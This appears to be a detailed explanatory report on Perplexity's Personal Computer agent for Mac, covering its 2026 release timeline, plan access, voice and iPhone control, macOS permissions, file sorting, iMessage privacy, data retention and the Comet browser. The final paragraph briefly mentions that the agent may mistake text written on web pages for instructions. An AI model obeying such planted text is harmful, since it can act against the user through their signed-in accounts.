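# Perplexity's Personal Computer for Mac: the April 2026 release

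## What Perplexity released on 16 April 2026, and to whom

Personal Computer is an AI system that works on the user's own Mac. To finish a task the user has described in ordinary words, it reads and changes files, operates programs such as Notes and Mail, and browses the web. Perplexity began releasing it on 16 April 2026 to subscribers of its $200-a-month Max plan and to people who had joined a waitlist. Its $20 Pro plan did not include Personal Computer that day, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026).

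Perplexity became known for a search product that answers questions in paragraphs with citations to web pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI agent to Windows* (2026). The company does not build the most advanced AI models itself. It sells products that send each task to whichever outside model suits it, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

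An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, instead of only answering. In Perplexity's launch example, the user opens a to-do list in Notes and asks Personal Computer to do what is on it. The orchestrator is the model that plans such a task, assigns its parts to subagents and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that the orchestrator starts for one of those parts, so one subagent might look up train times while another drafts a reply to a colleague. A connector lets the agent use an online service, such as Gmail or Slack, through the user's account. The agent can also directly operate Comet, Perplexity's web browser, to use websites that have no connector.

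### Three names

Much of the confusion about who could use the product comes from its names. Perplexity launched Perplexity Computer, its cloud product, in late February 2026. Users give it a task on the web or on a phone, and it does the work on Perplexity's servers.

Personal Computer extends the same system to the user's own machine. Perplexity told MacTech (2026) that it "gives that cloud agent access to the local environment where work happens". Users install the Perplexity Mac app to get Personal Computer. The app also contains Perplexity's ordinary search product, so a person can have the app without the agent.

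Journalists did not always distinguish between these. Thurrott's *Perplexity's Personal Computer is Now Available for All Mac Users* called Personal Computer a local version of the cloud product, and HotHardware's *Perplexity's Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users* described the Mac app as taking the system off Perplexity's servers. Both overstate how much of the spring 2026 product ran locally. Perplexity told MacTech that the planning and the heavier work still happened in its cloud. By November 2026, Perplexity had blurred the names further by calling the same product line "Computer for Mac".

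The plans gained access to the cloud agent and to its desktop extension at different times:

| Plan | Perplexity Computer (cloud) | Personal Computer on Mac | Personal Computer on Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subscription | Limited free turns on the web for some US accounts, September 2026 | No; other functions of the Mac app from 7 May | Not in the first release |
| Pro, $20 a month | March 2026 | Rollout announced 17 April; all subscribers by 7 May | Not in the first release |
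| Max, $200 a month | February 2026 | 16 April | 28 July |
| Enterprise | March 2026 | 7 May | 28 July, Enterprise Max only |

### From a dedicated Mac mini to any recent Mac

When Perplexity launched its cloud product, Perplexity Computer, in February, it used as a selling point that the product ran remotely, in a locked-down environment, instead of on the user's machine. Speaking to Fortune on 25 February, chief executive Aravind Srinivas compared agents with broad access to a local machine, such as the open-source OpenClaw, to malware, because they can so easily damage or expose data (Goldman, 2026, *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*). At that point only Max subscribers could use Perplexity Computer.

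Two weeks later, on 11 March, the company announced a product that would have access to the local machine after all. The announcement came at Ask 2026, its first developer conference, in San Francisco. The product was narrower than the one Perplexity shipped in April. The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026) reported that the software would run continuously on a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, which the customer would have to supply. Only Max subscribers would get it, and their $200 monthly fee included 10,000 credits, the units Perplexity uses to meter agent work.

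Perplexity's wording made the Mac mini sound like part of the product. Its announcement, quoted in Hall's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is a cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini*, described Personal Computer as working "through a continuously running Mac mini". Two days later, the company's release notes, which the site Releasebot collects in *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), referred to "a dedicated Mac mini". A reader in March could fairly conclude that the agent needed a second computer, always on and set aside for it. Perplexity also didn't offer a general download yet. It opened a waitlist and promised support to an "initial cohort".

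Early-access invitations went out at the start of April, according to TestingCatalog (2026), a site that covers unreleased features of AI products. AppleInsider (2026) likewise described the 16 April release as expanding a limited preview.

By then a Mac mini was no longer required. MacRumors reported that any Mac running macOS 14 Sonoma or later would work, though Perplexity still recommended a Mac mini for people who wanted the agent to run around the clock. The company's May notes confirmed that users could run it on a desktop, laptop or Mac mini. Anyone who already owned a suitable Mac now had to buy only the subscription. The change also meant that the agent would typically run on a person's everyday computer, which usually holds all their files, whereas a dedicated Mac mini can hold only the files its owner chooses to put there.

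The April release did not need a powerful Mac because Perplexity's servers did the demanding work. The modes added in the autumn do need one because they run a model on the Mac itself. The mode that splits a task between the Mac and the cloud requires an Apple-silicon processor, macOS 15 and at least 24 GB of memory. Perplexity recommends 36 GB for the fully local mode, which Hall (2026) reported on 20 October in *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline*.

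### Who had access in April

Everyone agrees about Max subscribers, who could use Personal Computer from 16 April. The accounts diverge over the waitlist and over Pro.

Perplexity made two different statements on the same day about when people on the waitlist would get access. In a post on X, which TestingCatalog reproduced, the company promised the product to all Max subscribers "and everyone on the waitlist starting today". Engadget's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI assistant to Mac* and Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac* both reported that, in its longer announcement, Perplexity put Max subscribers first and said it would bring the product to other users "soon", starting with those on the waitlist. The difference mattered mainly to people on the waitlist with cheaper plans, who could read the post as offering access that day and the announcement as offering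 it later, ahead of other users.

MacRumors and the Apple news site 9to5Mac reported on 16 April that Personal Computer was not available to Pro subscribers. 9to5Mac added that Pro did cover Perplexity Computer, the web-based cloud agent, which Perplexity had opened to Pro in March. But in its release notes of 17 April, Perplexity wrote that "full access is rolling out to all Pro subscribers".

The company probably didn't write that line later, when Pro users already had access, because Releasebot first recorded the entry on 17 April. The two accounts are compatible, since the journalists described what each plan included on the 16th, and the company described a process it had begun, or was about to begin, on the 17th. It is harder to establish how far that process got over the next three weeks. On 7 May, Hall's *Perplexity AI app introduces ‘all-new native Mac experience’ for Personal Computer*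 reported the company's statement that all Pro and Max subscribers could now use the feature. MacRumors and Engadget both implied that day that only Max subscribers had had it until then, so it is unlikely that large numbers of Pro users had been getting it since mid-April.

The best date for Pro access is 7 May, though some Pro subscribers may have received it earlier. A customer who subscribed in April would have paid ten times as much for Max as for Pro. At the monthly rate, Max cost $2,400 a year.

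An undated article from Germany, heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*, fits the second release, on 7 May, much better than the April one. It says the product has been available "for a few days" and is open to Pro and Enterprise subscribers as well as Max subscribers, from $17 a month with annual billing. If it described the April release, it would contradict MacRumors and 9to5Mac. Enterprise customers gained access on 7 May, and neither of Perplexity's April statements about access mentioned them. The article also repeats a point from the May launch, that Comet gives the agent access to websites without direct connectors. The "few days" therefore run from 7 May, so the article dates from around the middle of the month.

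### The new Mac app and "all Mac users"

On 7 May, Perplexity released a new Mac app and widened access to the agent inside it. MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026) reported that Pro and Enterprise customers now had Personal Computer, and that the company would retire its older Mac app within weeks. heise online noted that customers had to download the new app from Perplexity because the Mac App Store did not carry it.

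Heise online also understood Comet to be a requirement, but in the sentence it quoted, Perplexity only invites users to add Comet "to unlock browsing, research, and web automation". That wording suggests that without Comet the agent could still work on files and in Mac programs, but not in the browser. Heise online had no confirmation of whether the service was available in the European Union, but nothing on Perplexity's German-language website suggested that the company was blocking it there.

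Several outlets wrote that Personal Computer was now available to all Mac users. Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users* reported that everyone could download the app and use Personal Computer "for everyday queries, attachments and dictation". Thurrott called the feature free to access, but in the next sentence said it required a Pro or Max subscription. Perplexity added to the confusion on 11 May, when it wrote in its release notes that Personal Computer was available on Mac "for everyone".

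MacRumors reported that anyone with a Mac could download the app for free, but that the agent, Personal Computer, required a paid subscription. According to MacTech, all users could use the app for Perplexity queries, conversations and dictation from the desktop. Users could also attach a document to a question without paying, but they needed a subscription to have the agent sort a folder or work through a to-do list in Notes. Attaching a document gives Perplexity only the file the user picks, unlike giving an agent access to the disk.

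"Everyone" meant everyone on a paid plan. The lowest monthly price for the agent fell from $200 in April to $20, though Engadget noted that how much work subscribers could give it depended on their plan's credit limits.

In September Perplexity let eligible US users without a subscription try the cloud product, Computer on the web, for a limited number of turns before buying credits. The offer did not include the Mac agent, and when Perplexity added the fully local mode in the autumn, it again restricted access to Pro, Max and Enterprise subscribers.

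### Windows

In its notes of 17 April, Perplexity promised a Windows version "soon" and opened a waitlist for it. It announced the Windows version in early June. Riethmüller reported in *Perplexity brings AI agent "Personal Computer" to Windows* that the rollout would begin with subscribers to Max and Enterprise Max, the top plan for organisations. According to Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, it would begin with only those subscribers who had joined the waitlist.

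SiliconANGLE reported the release on 28 July, the day it came out. *Perplexity AI 助理進軍 Windows 平台 挑戰微軟搶攻企業生產力* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language report published the next morning, gave the same release date. Both said Max and Enterprise Max subscribers were the first to receive it.

Releasebot's collection wrongly lists the Windows version under 26 April 2026, ten days after the Mac release. Releasebot first recorded the entry on 5 August, and the rest of its contents date from the summer. In it Perplexity announces that Projects have replaced Spaces, its earlier shared workspaces, although the company was still adding features to Spaces on 4 May. The entry also describes Projects as using Brain, a memory system that Perplexity introduced in its notes of 13 July. Windows users therefore waited a little over three months longer than Mac users, and at first they needed one of the two most expensive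 plans, as Mac users had in April.

In September, Perplexity announced that HP would install the Perplexity app on new Windows PCs at the factory. The first would be the ZBook Ultra G3a, expected in October.

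## Starting a task by keyboard, voice or iPhone

A user at the Mac starts a task by pressing both Command keys and then typing or speaking. A user away from the Mac can send a task from an iPhone, but the Mac must be awake for any part that involves local files or apps.

### The keyboard shortcut

Pressing both Command keys opens a bar over the app in use, so the user can make a request without switching to the Perplexity window. *What is Personal Computer?*, a Perplexity help article by Castellano, calls it the floating task bar. Perplexity named it the Command Bar in the new Mac app that Hall covered in May. In June the company added a separate "command panel", a menu of modes and skills that opens when the user types a slash in the search box.

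The bar opens on top of other apps so that the user can make a request about what is already open. In Perplexity's launch example, the user presses the two keys with the to-do list open in Notes and makes the request without copying or attaching the list. eWeek's *Perplexity Launches ‘Personal Computer’ AI Assistant for Mac Users* (2026) quoted the company's explanation: "Computer sees your active app and surfaces the right tools automatically."

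"Sees" could mean that the agent knows which app is in front, or that it also reads what the app is displaying. Perplexity's sentence supports only the first meaning. The agent does read the list in the Notes example, but it could do so through its access to Notes after the user asks, without capturing the window when the bar appears. In Comet, Perplexity's browser, the agent can use more than the page on view. In its 11 May release notes, collected by Releasebot, Perplexity suggests asking the agent to summarise all open research tabs.

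MacRumors reported that Personal Computer also displays "quick actions" when it opens. These are probably the tools mentioned in the sentence eWeek quoted. They seem to be suggestions suited to the active app, which the user can pick instead of writing a request. Neither outlet gave an example, but a quick action might offer to draft a reply when an email is open.

Google's Gemini app for Mac uses the same two keys for a different purpose. Pressing both Command keys shares the front window with the chatbot, while Option and the space bar open a chat, according to *Download Gemini for desktop*. Google is also more exact about what the software receives. *Gemini for macOS* says that Gemini gets what is visible in that window. The user must also turn on a macOS permission to let it read whole web pages or every file in a shared folder.

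The same shortcut therefore sends the contents of a window in Gemini, but opens a place to enter a task in Personal Computer. Someone with both apps could trigger the wrong one. Google lets users change Gemini's shortcut, which would resolve the conflict.

### Voice

People can use their voice in Perplexity's Mac app for dictation, commands and conversation. Dictation only turns speech into text. A spoken command starts a task, just as a typed one would. In a conversation, the user can talk with the software while agents work, asking about the work or adding to it.

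Engadget reported on launch day that users could prompt Personal Computer by voice, and MacDailyNews' *Perplexity AI rolls out ‘Personal Computer for Mac,’ delivering advanced AI orchestration* (2026) also listed voice among its features. In its notes of 17 April, Perplexity called the feature "voice orchestration", but described users steering running agents by clicking to stop one or typing a follow-up instruction. The April voice feature is therefore best understood as a way to assign a task, rather than to direct agents already at work.

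A 25 March post on OpenAI's developer blog described how Perplexity had built the voice agent in its cloud product with OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for software that listens and speaks. Users could therefore talk with the cloud agent to some extent before the Mac release. In April, Perplexity connected voice to an agent that could also reach the user's files.

Dictation featured in the company's description of the new Mac app on 7 May. Perplexity then improved all three uses of voice over the following months:

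- In the summer, it began giving voice conversations some background on the user, such as profession and interests, so that the user would not have to explain it each time.
- In September, it added a filter that reduces background noise during voice calls and dictation on the iPhone and Mac.
- On 28 October, it moved voice mode on the Mac and the web to gpt-live-1, an OpenAI model that can listen while it speaks.

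The October update changed the most. Hall (2026) reported in *Perplexity upgrades Mac app with ChatGPT-powered voice mode* that Pro and Max subscribers could now work across several Computer sessions, start new tasks and manage Projects in one spoken session. For example, according to Perplexity's notes of 6 November, a user can ask to see the latest file in a project, then have the agent compare three vendors and save the results there, without leaving the conversation.

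In April, a user could tell the agent to sort the Downloads folder. By November, the user could also ask about another task while the sorting continued, and start a third.

### Control from an iPhone

When a user starts a task from an iPhone, the phone sends the instruction and the Mac opens the files and apps. In an example from Perplexity's September notes, a user asks the agent from the phone to update a presentation with material from the MacBook's Documents folder. The presentation and the material are both on the MacBook, so the user doesn't need copies on the phone.

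AppleInsider wrote that a task begun on an iPhone can move to the Mac and continue there. More precisely, the agent never does the work on the phone. In April Perplexity's servers planned the task and called on the Mac for the steps that needed it. (A mode added in September can also process sensitive steps of such a task on the Mac.)

According to Castellano, someone with an agent running on a Mac mini can also pause or adjust its work from an iPhone or any other device. Thurrott reported in May that this remote control runs through Perplexity's mobile app. HotHardware noted that the agent works in the background until it needs the user to approve or decide something. A user who misses the request may return to find the task unfinished. On 11 May Perplexity announced better notifications for these requests and for completed tasks.

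Some tasks sent from a phone do not need the Mac at all. Perplexity had put its cloud agent in the iPhone app by mid-March, so a user could have it compare hotel prices while the Mac at home was off. Once a task requires a local file or a native app, several things must be in place:

- The Mac must be on and awake, with an internet connection.
- The Perplexity app must be running on it.
- The user must already have given the app access to the files and programs that the task involves.

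MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* and Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* reported in September that the Mac had to be on and running Perplexity for the new mode for sensitive steps to work. The same must have been true in April, because Perplexity's servers cannot open a file on a sleeping Mac.

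Perplexity's rival Anthropic states the same limit for Dispatch, its feature for sending tasks from a phone to a desktop computer. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* says the computer must be awake with the Claude app open, and that users should start a cloud session if they want work to continue while the computer is off.

eWeek added that starting a task remotely relied on "the latest iOS update". It may have meant an update to Perplexity's iPhone app, since the requirements in Castellano's article cover only the Mac.

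### "Always on" and the Mac mini

Personal Computer is "always on" when the Perplexity app runs in the background on a Mac that stays awake and online. It can then accept or continue a task at any hour. Any supported Mac can run the app, and Perplexity told MacTech that it could run continuously "on a Mac or Mac mini".

iClarified's *Perplexity Launches 'Personal Computer' for Mac to Automate Desktop Workflows* (2026) reported that Perplexity recommends the Mac mini because people often leave one on around the clock, which keeps the agent and the files available while the owner is out with a phone. The recommendation is not based on speed. An iMac would work as well, but either machine has to be kept from going to sleep.

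Castellano writes that on a Mac mini the agent keeps "working even when your laptop is closed". The laptop and the Mac mini are separate computers, so this doesn't mean that a closed MacBook will keep working. If someone uses a MacBook to ask the agent to sort a folder of contracts, closing the MacBook won't interrupt the task as long as the agent and the folder are on a Mac mini at home.

If the files are on the MacBook itself, the sorting stops when the lid closes, because a MacBook normally goes to sleep then. Perplexity's servers could still finish any web research in the task, but the agent could not save the results in the folder until the MacBook woke. AppleInsider wrote that the agent's processes can resume without relaunching, so the job might continue once the owner opened the lid, though the site did not describe testing this. A MacBook connected to power and an external display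 can stay awake with its lid closed, so the agent could keep working.

For someone who owns just a laptop, the agent therefore works only while the laptop is open. That is enough for the to-do list in Notes, but not for the overnight and weekend jobs that Castellano suggests. Those jobs need what iClarified's *Perplexity Highlights 24/7 Mac Mini Use While Expanding 'Computer' Platform* (2026) called "dedicated, always-on hardware", but HotHardware noted in May that Mac minis were hard to find.

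Perplexity's notes of 13 March described an agent that "monitors triggers" and "executes proactive tasks" without waiting for a new request, but the main examples at the April launch all began with a user's request. The cloud product could already run scheduled tasks in March, and in October Perplexity added Automations, which start on a schedule or when something happens in a connected app. For example, the agent can draft a recovery plan when a supplier emails about a delay. Automations run in Computer on the web, so work that involves only online services no longer needs a Mac that is always awake.

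### Two-factor authentication

In a launch post reproduced in Hall's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI assistant feature launches on Mac for subscribers* (2026), Perplexity wrote that Personal Computer could work on the desktop and local files "using 2FA" for tasks started on an iPhone. Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, often a code on a phone. Perplexity did not explain in the post what the user had to confirm or when, and journalists came to different conclusions.

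AppleInsider reported that sensitive actions required two-factor authentication (2FA). If so, a user might start sorting files from the phone freely but have to confirm their identity before the agent did something riskier, such as sending an email. heise online reported that, in its setup instructions, Perplexity wanted access to a connected smartphone, for example to confirm 2FA requests. heise called this probably the most dangerous step. Read literally, it means the phone could help the agent pass other services' login checks, such as a code sent by a bank.

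The company's documents best support a third reading, that 2FA applies to remote sessions. Castellano writes that 2FA secures sessions on a Mac mini, and separately that "on-device authorization" protects sensitive steps. Perplexity likewise promised "explicit approval" for sensitive actions in its March notes, which don't mention 2FA. AppleInsider probably merged the two protections.

heise online may have been describing how a user links a phone to the Mac, since it added that the same access would let people start tasks when away from the computer. Neither the launch post nor Castellano's article gives the agent permission to confirm codes for other services. But heise online was working from the setup instructions, so its account remains a reason to check what the app requests before connecting a phone.

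Perplexity also left the scope of the check unclear. The launch post applies it to any task started from an iPhone, but Castellano mentions 2FA only for a Mac mini, so MacBook owners cannot be certain they have the same protection. The company did not specify in either place whether users confirm their identity once, when they link the phone, or every time they start a session. If only once, a thief with the unlocked phone could send tasks to the Mac without passing another check. A check at every session would confirm who was giving the instructions, but the agent could still misunderstand them and reorganise the wrong folder.

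## Access to files, messages and Mac apps

Whether a user starts a task at the desk or from a phone, Personal Computer can work only with what the user has opened to it. The tasks Perplexity advertised involve four kinds of access:

- The agent reads a file. Nothing on the Mac changes, but the agent learns what the file contains and may send the contents to Perplexity's servers.
- The agent changes a file. It can edit the contents, rename the file, move it or create a new one.
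- The agent operates an app. It does in Mail or Notes what the user could do there with a mouse and keyboard.
- The agent uses an online account through a connector. Perplexity's servers exchange data directly with a service such as Gmail, so the Mac can be off. HotHardware put the number of connectors at over 400 in May.

The table matches these to the advertised tasks. Its last column is inferred from how macOS works, because Perplexity's help article on the product does not list the permissions each task needs.

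| Advertised task | Access it needs | Likely macOS permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read a to-do list in Notes | Operating an app | Automation or Accessibility |
| Sort a messy Downloads folder | Reading and changing files | The user's choice of that folder |
| Compare a local document with information on the web | Reading a file | The user's choice of a folder |
| Reply to an email | Operating Mail, or using a connector | Automation or Accessibility for Mail; none for a connector |
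| Reply to an iMessage | Reading the conversation and operating Messages | Full Disk Access to search old messages; Automation or Accessibility to send |
| Use a website that has no connector | Operating Comet | Unclear, since Comet is Perplexity's own browser |

Completing the to-do list could require all four kinds of access if one item is "email the landlord" and the next is "file the receipts".

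The agent can sometimes reach the same information in more than one way. Castellano lists Slack among the Mac apps that Personal Computer operates, and Slack also has a connector. If a user removes the connector but stays signed in to the Slack app, the agent can still reach Slack through the app.

### The macOS permissions

Users control what each app may do under Privacy & Security in the Mac's System Settings. Five of the permissions that Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* describes matter here:

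- Files and Folders lets an app use files in particular locations, such as Downloads or Documents.
- Full Disk Access opens all files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari. It also covers Time Machine backups and some administrative settings for everyone who uses the Mac.
- Accessibility lets an app run scripts and system commands to control the Mac. An agent can use it to press buttons and read the text in a window.
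- Automation lets one app control another. An agent could use it to tell Mail to create a draft, without clicking anything.
- Screen & System Audio Recording lets an app capture what is on the screen.

An app cannot grant itself these permissions. macOS usually shows an alert when an app first needs a permission, and the user allows or refuses it. For Full Disk Access, the user has to switch the app on in System Settings. On a Mac that an employer manages, the IT department may control some of these settings instead.

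Personal Computer needs the macOS Accessibility permission. Both heise online and Times of AI, which published a setup guide after the May release, list it among the setup steps. Neither mentions the Automation or Screen Recording permissions. The agent may request Automation later, when it first sends a command to another app. It may not need Screen Recording, because Accessibility already lets it read much of a window's contents.

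In its *Mac User Guide*, Apple advises people to grant Accessibility access only to apps they "know and trust". It adds that an app with this access can also get contacts, calendars and other information, which then fall under the app maker's privacy policy instead of Apple's.

macOS gives a permission to an app, and cannot limit it to one task. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains that when a program without windows of its own asks for data, macOS checks the permissions of the app responsible for it. A user who turns on Full Disk Access so that Personal Computer can search old messages has therefore also turned it on for the next task, until they switch it off.

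### One folder or the whole disk

Published accounts differ on how much disk access Personal Computer requires. According to heise online, users choose which folders the agent may work with. Times of AI tells users to grant Full Disk Access so that the agent can read, organise and search local files.

Heise online is probably right about ordinary files. Castellano also writes that users can "connect any folder", which would add little if the app could already read the whole disk. Times of AI does not explain why choosing a folder would not be enough. Full Disk Access may still be necessary for some features, especially searching stored iMessages. Someone who only wants a folder sorted could try without it first.

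If the user picks the Downloads folder, the agent can read the files in it. With Full Disk Access, it could also read years of email, Safari history and backups, which may hold files the user has since deleted.

When a user picks a folder in an app, macOS treats the choice as consent. In a demonstration by The Eclectic Light Company, an app listed the contents of a protected folder the user had picked and opened a file from it without triggering a privacy alert. If the app tries to open a protected folder that the user hasn't picked, macOS first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access.

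However, this kind of consent leaves no entry in System Settings, according to the blog post *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*. One reader commented that resetting an app's permissions and restarting did not end its access, and that they had to start the Mac from another volume and delete a hidden attribute. A user who wants to revoke Personal Computer's access to a folder should therefore check the Perplexity app as well as System Settings.

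Connecting only one folder does not necessarily keep the agent out of others. Castellano names Finder, the Mac's file browser, among the apps the agent can operate. With Accessibility switched on, the agent could in principle open a different folder in Finder, or open a document in another app and read the text from the window. Perplexity's own software may block this, but macOS would not prevent it just because the user had connected only Downloads. *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac Explained*, which Gadget Hacks published between the April and May releases, noted that the company had not publicly explained how it scopes macOS permissions or how users revoke them.

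Apple has since become more wary of Full Disk Access. In early October 2026, it announced that users would have to take explicit action before an app could have the permission, according to *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026). It gave no date for the change. Apple created the permission so that backup programs could work, but it now warns that some developers' use of it could expose people's mail, messages, documents and web history, and that users may not understand this when they agree. On 5 December, Bonnett (2026) wrote in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* that more and more AI agents were asking for the permission and that Apple strongly advised against granting it to them.

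### Sorting a Downloads folder

In one of Perplexity's launch examples, the agent sorts a cluttered Downloads folder into sensibly named project folders. The eight files below are invented to show how this might work for a freelance designer in London.

| File | What it is | Where the agent might put it | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice_8841.pdf | A printer's invoice dated 04/05/2026 | Invoices, as "2026-04-05 Printer" | In Britain the date means 4 May |
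| Contract_FINAL.docx | An early version of a client contract | Client project, as "Contract" | This version is out of date |
| Contract (1).docx | The version the client agreed to | Client project, as "Contract old" | This is the current version |
| FontTool.dmg | An installer | Installers | Probably nothing |
| IMG_2207.jpg | A photograph of a whiteboard from a client meeting | Photos | It belongs with the client project |
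| rates.csv | A price list that a spreadsheet in Documents links to | Finance, as "Rates 2026" | The spreadsheet may no longer find it |
| boarding-pass.pdf | A boarding pass for a visit to the client | Travel | The designer needs it for an expense claim |
| scan0007.pdf | A scanned passport | Unsorted | The agent may have to read it to find out what it is |

An agent has to go through roughly these steps:

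1. It lists the files, with their names, types and dates.
2. It reads the ones whose names do not reveal enough. "FontTool.dmg" is clear from the name, but "scan0007.pdf" could be anything.
3. It classifies the files, by project where it can and otherwise by type.
4. It proposes a name and a folder for each.
5. It renames and moves them.

The agent needs permission to read for the first two steps and permission to make changes for the last. Connecting Downloads is enough if the new project folders are inside it, but if the designer keeps client work in Documents, the agent needs access there too.

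The agent can make different mistakes at each step. At the second step, it may send a picture of the passport to Perplexity's servers just to find out where to file it. At the third step, it has to decide which contract is current, and the word "FINAL" in a file name is poor evidence. The date the file was last saved is better but still unreliable, since a person can open an old version and save it again. The best evidence is the email in which the client accepted the contract, but an agent that can open only Downloads can't read that email.

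The price list is harder to file correctly because a spreadsheet in Documents links to its original location. "Finance" is a reasonable folder for rates.csv, and moving the file doesn't change its figures, but the spreadsheet may display an error or keep using old prices the next time the designer opens it. The agent would have to inspect the spreadsheet to know about the link. Connecting only Downloads protects the rest of the Mac but also prevents the agent from making that check.

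The folder would look tidy in all of these cases. Perplexity says users can reverse the agent's actions, but the designer first has to notice the mistake, perhaps weeks later when sending the wrong contract to a client. It is safer to ask the agent to list its proposed changes before it moves anything, and to tell it which files other programs use.

### iMessage

At launch, Perplexity listed iMessage, Apple Mail and Calendar among the apps the agent could work in. Messages are harder to handle than files in Downloads because other people write part of every conversation.

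Reading a conversation and sending a message usually require different permissions. Messages stores its conversations in a database on the Mac that other apps can read only with Full Disk Access. *Permissions*, the documentation for AiMessage, another program that works with Messages, lists Full Disk Access for reading the database and Automation for sending. Anthropic's iMessage plugin for Claude also needs Full Disk Access to read the database, and it sends replies through AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling apps. *Why does the iMessage and Phone Log integration require full disk access?*, from the contacts app Clay, explains that macOS offers no narrower permission the app could request.

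Personal Computer probably works the same way if it searches old messages. To reply to a single message, it could open Messages and read the conversation in the window, which would require only the Accessibility permission. That would be a slow way to find an address that a friend sent two years ago.

OpenAI's comparable feature gives an idea of the access users have to grant. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search conversations on a Mac, draft replies and send them. Fortune (2026) reported that the plugin needs Full Disk Access, Accessibility and permission to use AppleScript. OpenAI told Fortune that turning on the plugin does not by itself make ChatGPT index or read the user's messages. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), the user must approve each message by default, and OpenAI warns against giving standing approval.

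That kind of approval suits sending messages, which go out under the user's name and may commit them to something, such as a price or a dinner date. The user can read the draft first and catch a mistake, and the recipient can question anything odd.

TestingCatalog (2026) reported that Personal Computer asks for explicit approval before sensitive steps, but not whether reading a conversation counts as one. If a user asks the agent to search a group chat for an evening when everyone is free for dinner, it may also read a friend's message about a medical test. The user agreed to the search, but the friend did not and has no way of knowing that it happened.

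Walsh, whom Fortune interviewed about the ChatGPT plugin, objected that anyone he messaged would never learn that a third party was inside the application. He said that for people who choose encrypted messaging for sensitive conversations, "it becomes dangerous". Encryption does not prevent this access because it protects messages as they travel between devices, and the agent reads them after the user's Mac has decrypted them. Apple similarly warned in October that Full Disk Access for communication apps can compromise the privacy of the people users write to.

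An agent may go through a user's whole conversation with a friend to answer a small question, and the messages may reach a company with which the friend has no account or agreement. A person who shows or forwards a friend's message, by contrast, picks one message and one recipient. The user cannot give approval on the friend's behalf, so the considerate course is to keep the agent out of sensitive conversations or to ask the other people first.

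### What Perplexity keeps and uses for training

The effect on the friend depends partly on how long Perplexity keeps the message and whether it trains AI models on it. The company's general help article on data collection does not mention iMessage, so the rules it gives for other content are the best guide.

Perplexity states in that undated article that it may use data from Free, Pro and Max accounts to train AI models unless the user turns off "AI data retention" under Preferences in the account settings. Turning it off affects only data that Perplexity collects afterwards, and the company says it cannot remove earlier training data. It never trains on data from Enterprise customers.

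The "AI data retention" setting has a misleading name. It controls whether Perplexity uses data for training, and switching it off does not make the company delete the data it holds. Perplexity says it may still process that data to run the service, comply with the law and improve its products.

On how long Perplexity keeps data, the published accounts changed during the year:

- In March 2026, a month before the Mac release, Cape (2026) reported that Perplexity kept chats until the user deleted them and uploaded files for 30 days. It removed account data within 30 days after a user closed the account.
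- On 5 July, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that Perplexity had restructured its privacy policy and renamed it a Privacy Notice.
- On 8 July, Terms.Law (2026) found no fixed retention periods in the notice. Perplexity keeps data "as long as necessary" for its purposes and promises deletion only where the law requires it.
- The version that ConductAtlas captured in October carries the date 19 October 2026. According to its summary, Perplexity may still use prompts, uploads and outputs to improve its AI models.

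Software produced both the Terms.Law assessment and the ConductAtlas summary, so they are a guide to the notice and no substitute for reading it.

ConductAtlas reports that Perplexity does not train on the content of emails in its Email Assistant, a separate feature that users link to their email provider. This exception does not necessarily cover emails that Personal Computer reads in Apple's Mail app, and is even less likely to cover iMessages. Once the agent has sent the text of a conversation to Perplexity's servers, the text most likely counts as ordinary user content. On a Pro or Max plan, Perplexity could train on it unless the user had already turned off the training setting.

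It is also unclear how long the agent's own records are kept. Fastio's *How to Configure Perplexity Personal Computer Privacy and Data Controls* notes that Perplexity had published no separate retention period for Personal Computer sessions or for logs of the agent's actions. Fastio sells storage for the output of AI agents, so it has an interest in the question. Perplexity states in Slack's app directory that it stores data indefinitely for the Slack version of Computer.

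Perplexity gives enterprise customers firmer terms, deleting the files they upload after seven days. However, it keeps the conversation that contained those files unless the customer asks for its deletion. If an agent has summarised a contract in that conversation, the summary remains after the file is deleted.

Since the autumn, users with a powerful enough Mac have been able to avoid much of this. Voorhees (2026) reported in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* that in the fully local mode, data goes to the cloud only with the user's approval. The agent still reads the friend's message, but the text can stay on the Mac.

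### What Comet adds

Even 400 connectors leave out most of the web. A local print shop's order page or a council's parking-permit site is unlikely to have one. With Comet, the agent can open such a site, read the page, click and type.

Morales writes in *Comet for Enterprise*, a Perplexity help article, that the Comet browser's agent can find flights that fit the user's calendar, fill in forms, manage email subscriptions and carry a task from one site to another. Morales adds that the agent always checks with the user before important or sensitive actions.

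The agent works inside the user's signed-in sessions. After someone logs in to a website, the browser stores proof of the login so that they don't have to enter the password on every page. An agent that controls the browser can use the same proof. If the designer has logged in to the printer's site in Comet, the agent can see past orders and place a new one, and the site will treat its actions as the designer's.

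A signed-in browser usually gives the agent more access than a connector would. A service can limit a connector to certain actions, such as reading a calendar without changing it, but in a signed-in browser the agent can use nearly everything the account holder can. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* warned staff that the browser could read and act on content in the university's corporate systems and internal portals, which outside companies normally cannot reach. The agent also reads whatever strangers have written on the pages it visits and may mistake it for instructions.

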